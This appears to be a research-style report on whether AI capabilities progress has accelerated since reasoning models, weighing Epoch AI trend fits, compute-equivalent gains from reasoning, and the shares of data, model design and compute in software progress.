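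The separate line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models rises by 14 points a year. When o1-preview was released, this line was 4.7 points above the line for older models, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. However, o1-mini's score of 136.6 was still within the 90% range that the older line gives for the next record, and only the full o1 was clearly above it. The rise to o1 was much faster than the earlier trend and larger than the noise, but it is doubtful whether the index counts as a continuous measure, since many benchmarks mark each answer as either right or wrong.

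### When the acceleration began

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. It fits two connected lines to record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval for the date of March 2023 to August 2024.

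This dating may be an artefact of the method, which requires the two lines to meet. If the record jumped in autumn 2024 and then rose faster than before, a fit that allows no jump could reach the higher level only by starting the steep line before the jump. The separate lines for reasoning models and older models illustrate the size of this effect, since they cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards, seven months before o1-preview.

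Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, including one that allows a jump, by how well each predicts scores over the following six months. It uses four measures:

- the Capabilities Index
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks
- the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time

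For the mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question, and set the chance of a correct answer to

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a describes how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. With a equal to 1, a model one unit above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 73% of the time. Because this ability scale has no ceiling, strong models remain distinguishable even after they have nearly finished the easier tests.

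On three of the measures, fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear how abrupt the change was. Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

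METR's time horizons are rough measurements too. Epoch AI found that their growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024, around the time o1-preview was released. In the data behind that estimate, o1's horizon is 39 minutes, with an interval from 18 to 84. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the recent trend for the most capable models is hard to measure.

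### Why the timing doesn't identify a cause

Even a clear jump in performance at o1 would show only that some part of its recipe worked. Epoch AI points out that over the same few months, developers spent more computation on each answer, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the recipe, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training data was synthetic or whether a grader scored individual steps. A different base model could also explain part of the jump.

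Pairs of related models narrow this down. Epoch AI's table includes these:

| Model without long reasoning | Related reasoning model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 (144.8) | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 (129.4) | o1 (142.7) | 13.3 |

DeepSeek's pair is the most useful because the two models share a base model and DeepSeek described how it trained them. The difference between them may still understate the effect of reasoning, since DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier reasoning model. GPT-4o is only the likely predecessor of o1, and the larger gap between those two may include other improvements.

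A gain of six or seven points equals about half a year of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. It could account for much of the rise in late 2024, but a single gain can't sustain that pace for almost two years. Developers must have kept making improvements, such as more reinforcement learning, better data, better base models or longer chains of thought.

The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 suggests that post-training, the stages of training after pretraining, mattered a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training for a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 12.4 points higher on the index, only 161 days later. Total training compute can't explain that gain, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, better data and longer reasoning.

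### What reasoning is worth in compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then uses it to work out how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model.

On GPQA Diamond's science questions, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. The analysis applies the same method to the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to two mathematics benchmarks. The equivalent compute gains ranged from about 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10 times. Developers probably used less than 20% extra training compute to achieve this gain.

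The extra computation happens when the model answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would be the product of two gains of about 3.2 times each. Extended thinking made the output 10 to 20 times as long. Even without it, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the apparent training gain may also come from longer answers.

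The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built on. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and that GPT-4o was the basis for o1 and possibly o3. Contaminated benchmarks could also distort the result. The fitted curve mixes older and newer GPT models, so it includes improvements in pretraining as well as the effect of more compute. This overstates the effect of compute and could understate what reasoning adds.

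Most benchmarks showed some gain, but in about 10% of those with suitable pairs of models, the average improvement was essentially zero. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. The tenfold figure comes from mathematics and science questions, whose answers a program can check.

### Estimates of yearly software progress

Reasoning training is one part of software progress, in which better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability each year. In a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho estimated that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50. Published estimates for pretraining cluster around a several-fold reduction a year, but their error bars run from a factor of about 1.1 to 300.

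One way to measure progress is to pick a capability level and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. This can produce absurd results when there are few models and their compute figures are uncertain. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with an estimated fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

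Another method fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release dates. Ho's earlier work assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Both methods also miss much of the progress in post-training, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for it.

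Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they answer different questions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking how quickly later models match an existing capability with less compute. Distillation can make the compute needed to catch up look very small, because the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the teacher model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, a gain of more than 30 times.

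### Better data or better model designs

Ho thinks most of the measured efficiency gain may come from better data. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Meanwhile, developers have replaced uncurated web pages with heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Supporters of this view also point to Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better.

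An experiment published in September 2026 tested the idea for pretraining. The researchers chose one open model recipe (which includes the model's design and settings such as the learning rate) and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and corpus, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

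These figures support the claim that data mattered more, but they don't measure the effect of synthetic data. Most of the corpora were selections from Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain mainly reflects better collection and filtering of web pages. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a broad corpus that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, did worse than a small collection of ordinary web pages, probably because scores on these benchmarks depend on knowledge of ordinary English prose.

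The experiment's small scale is also a problem. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen2.5-72B took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 780,000 times the experiment's largest compute budget. Bigger models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. They may also benefit more from design changes that keep a large training run stable, a benefit that a small experiment can't show.

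Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed common design improvements from small Transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most removals increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency over an LSTM, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

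They then used scaling experiments to estimate the gains at larger budgets. Their reconstruction attributes a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to these parts:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 |

The first two gains grow with compute, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data might explain some of it, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments with different datasets. They also extrapolated from models with at most 29 million weights.

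The study stops in 2023, so it provides little direct evidence about reasoning models, but it does show why yearly rates of progress can mislead. In a series of models that all use the same improved Transformer, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency gain over an ordinary Transformer is always a factor of 2, so there is no yearly progress. Yet efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when the same models are compared with an LSTM, although nobody has invented anything new.

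Ho doubts that such an effect explains the most recent gains, because capabilities rose over the year before his newsletter without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### Other explanations for the pace

Developers have both changed their methods and increased their computing budgets. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending also pays for experiments and answering customers' questions, so it doesn't show how much more training each new model received.

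More compute and better techniques partly overlap as explanations. Developers use compute to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, to produce synthetic training text, and to run reasoning models when they answer questions. Developers needed larger budgets to apply these techniques on the same scale, and the techniques gave them additional productive ways to spend the money.

Human work also explains part of the progress. Ho reports that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Some of this money pays experts to write questions, answers and reasoning. Some pays for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated websites, computers or other settings where a model can practise tasks and receive rewards. If a model improves because experts wrote thousands of new problems with answers,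 the gain depends on those problems, even if reinforcement learning was also necessary.

Developers may also have trained models towards the benchmarks. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that show acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where developers have made targeted efforts and programs can check answers. Uneven scores among frontier models are consistent with this. Barry and Lee give GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

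This pattern fits both narrow training for tests and a real gain in reasoning, since either would bring the fastest progress in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning work best. Tests on everyday work are more informative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though two of the six topped the Capabilities Index. A model can therefore achieve a record score and still fail at ordinary work, but the result doesn't show whether models have improved more slowly at such work than on benchmarks.

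### Which gains multiply and which overlap

Independent gains in compute efficiency multiply, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Many of the published figures are not independent:

| Figures | Can they be multiplied? |
|---|---|
| Reasoning training (about 3) and longer reasoning (about 3) | Yes, because Epoch AI obtained them by dividing up one total |
| Better pretraining data (12) and better model recipes (3.7) | Not in full, because the combined gain was smaller |
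| Software progress (10 a year) and better data | No, because better data is part of software progress |
| Software progress (10 a year) and reasoning (10 once) | No, because Ho's estimate already includes post-training |
| Software progress (10 a year) and training compute (4 a year) | Only if the software gain is the same at every budget |

In the September 2026 experiment, the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to 44 times. But the researchers measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined changes in design.

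These figures give a rough estimate of reasoning's share of software progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it grows 100-fold in two years, and a tenfold gain from reasoning accounts for half of that on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows 50-fold a year, the two-year total is 2,500-fold and reasoning's share falls to 29%. If it only doubles each year, the total is fourfold, which is less than the tenfold gain attributed to reasoning. The gain from reasoning could also be anywhere from 1 to 100 times, and this range covers only early reasoning models, not later gains from extending reinforcement learning.

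Too little information is public to make a similar calculation for synthetic data or process supervision in frontier models. Davidson and colleagues' factor of 8 for a verifier trained with process feedback can't be applied to models such as GPT-5, because their developers haven't disclosed whether they rewarded individual steps. A useful estimate for synthetic data would require training two large models with the same compute, one with the generated text and one with the best human text available, and then applying the same reinforcement learning to both.
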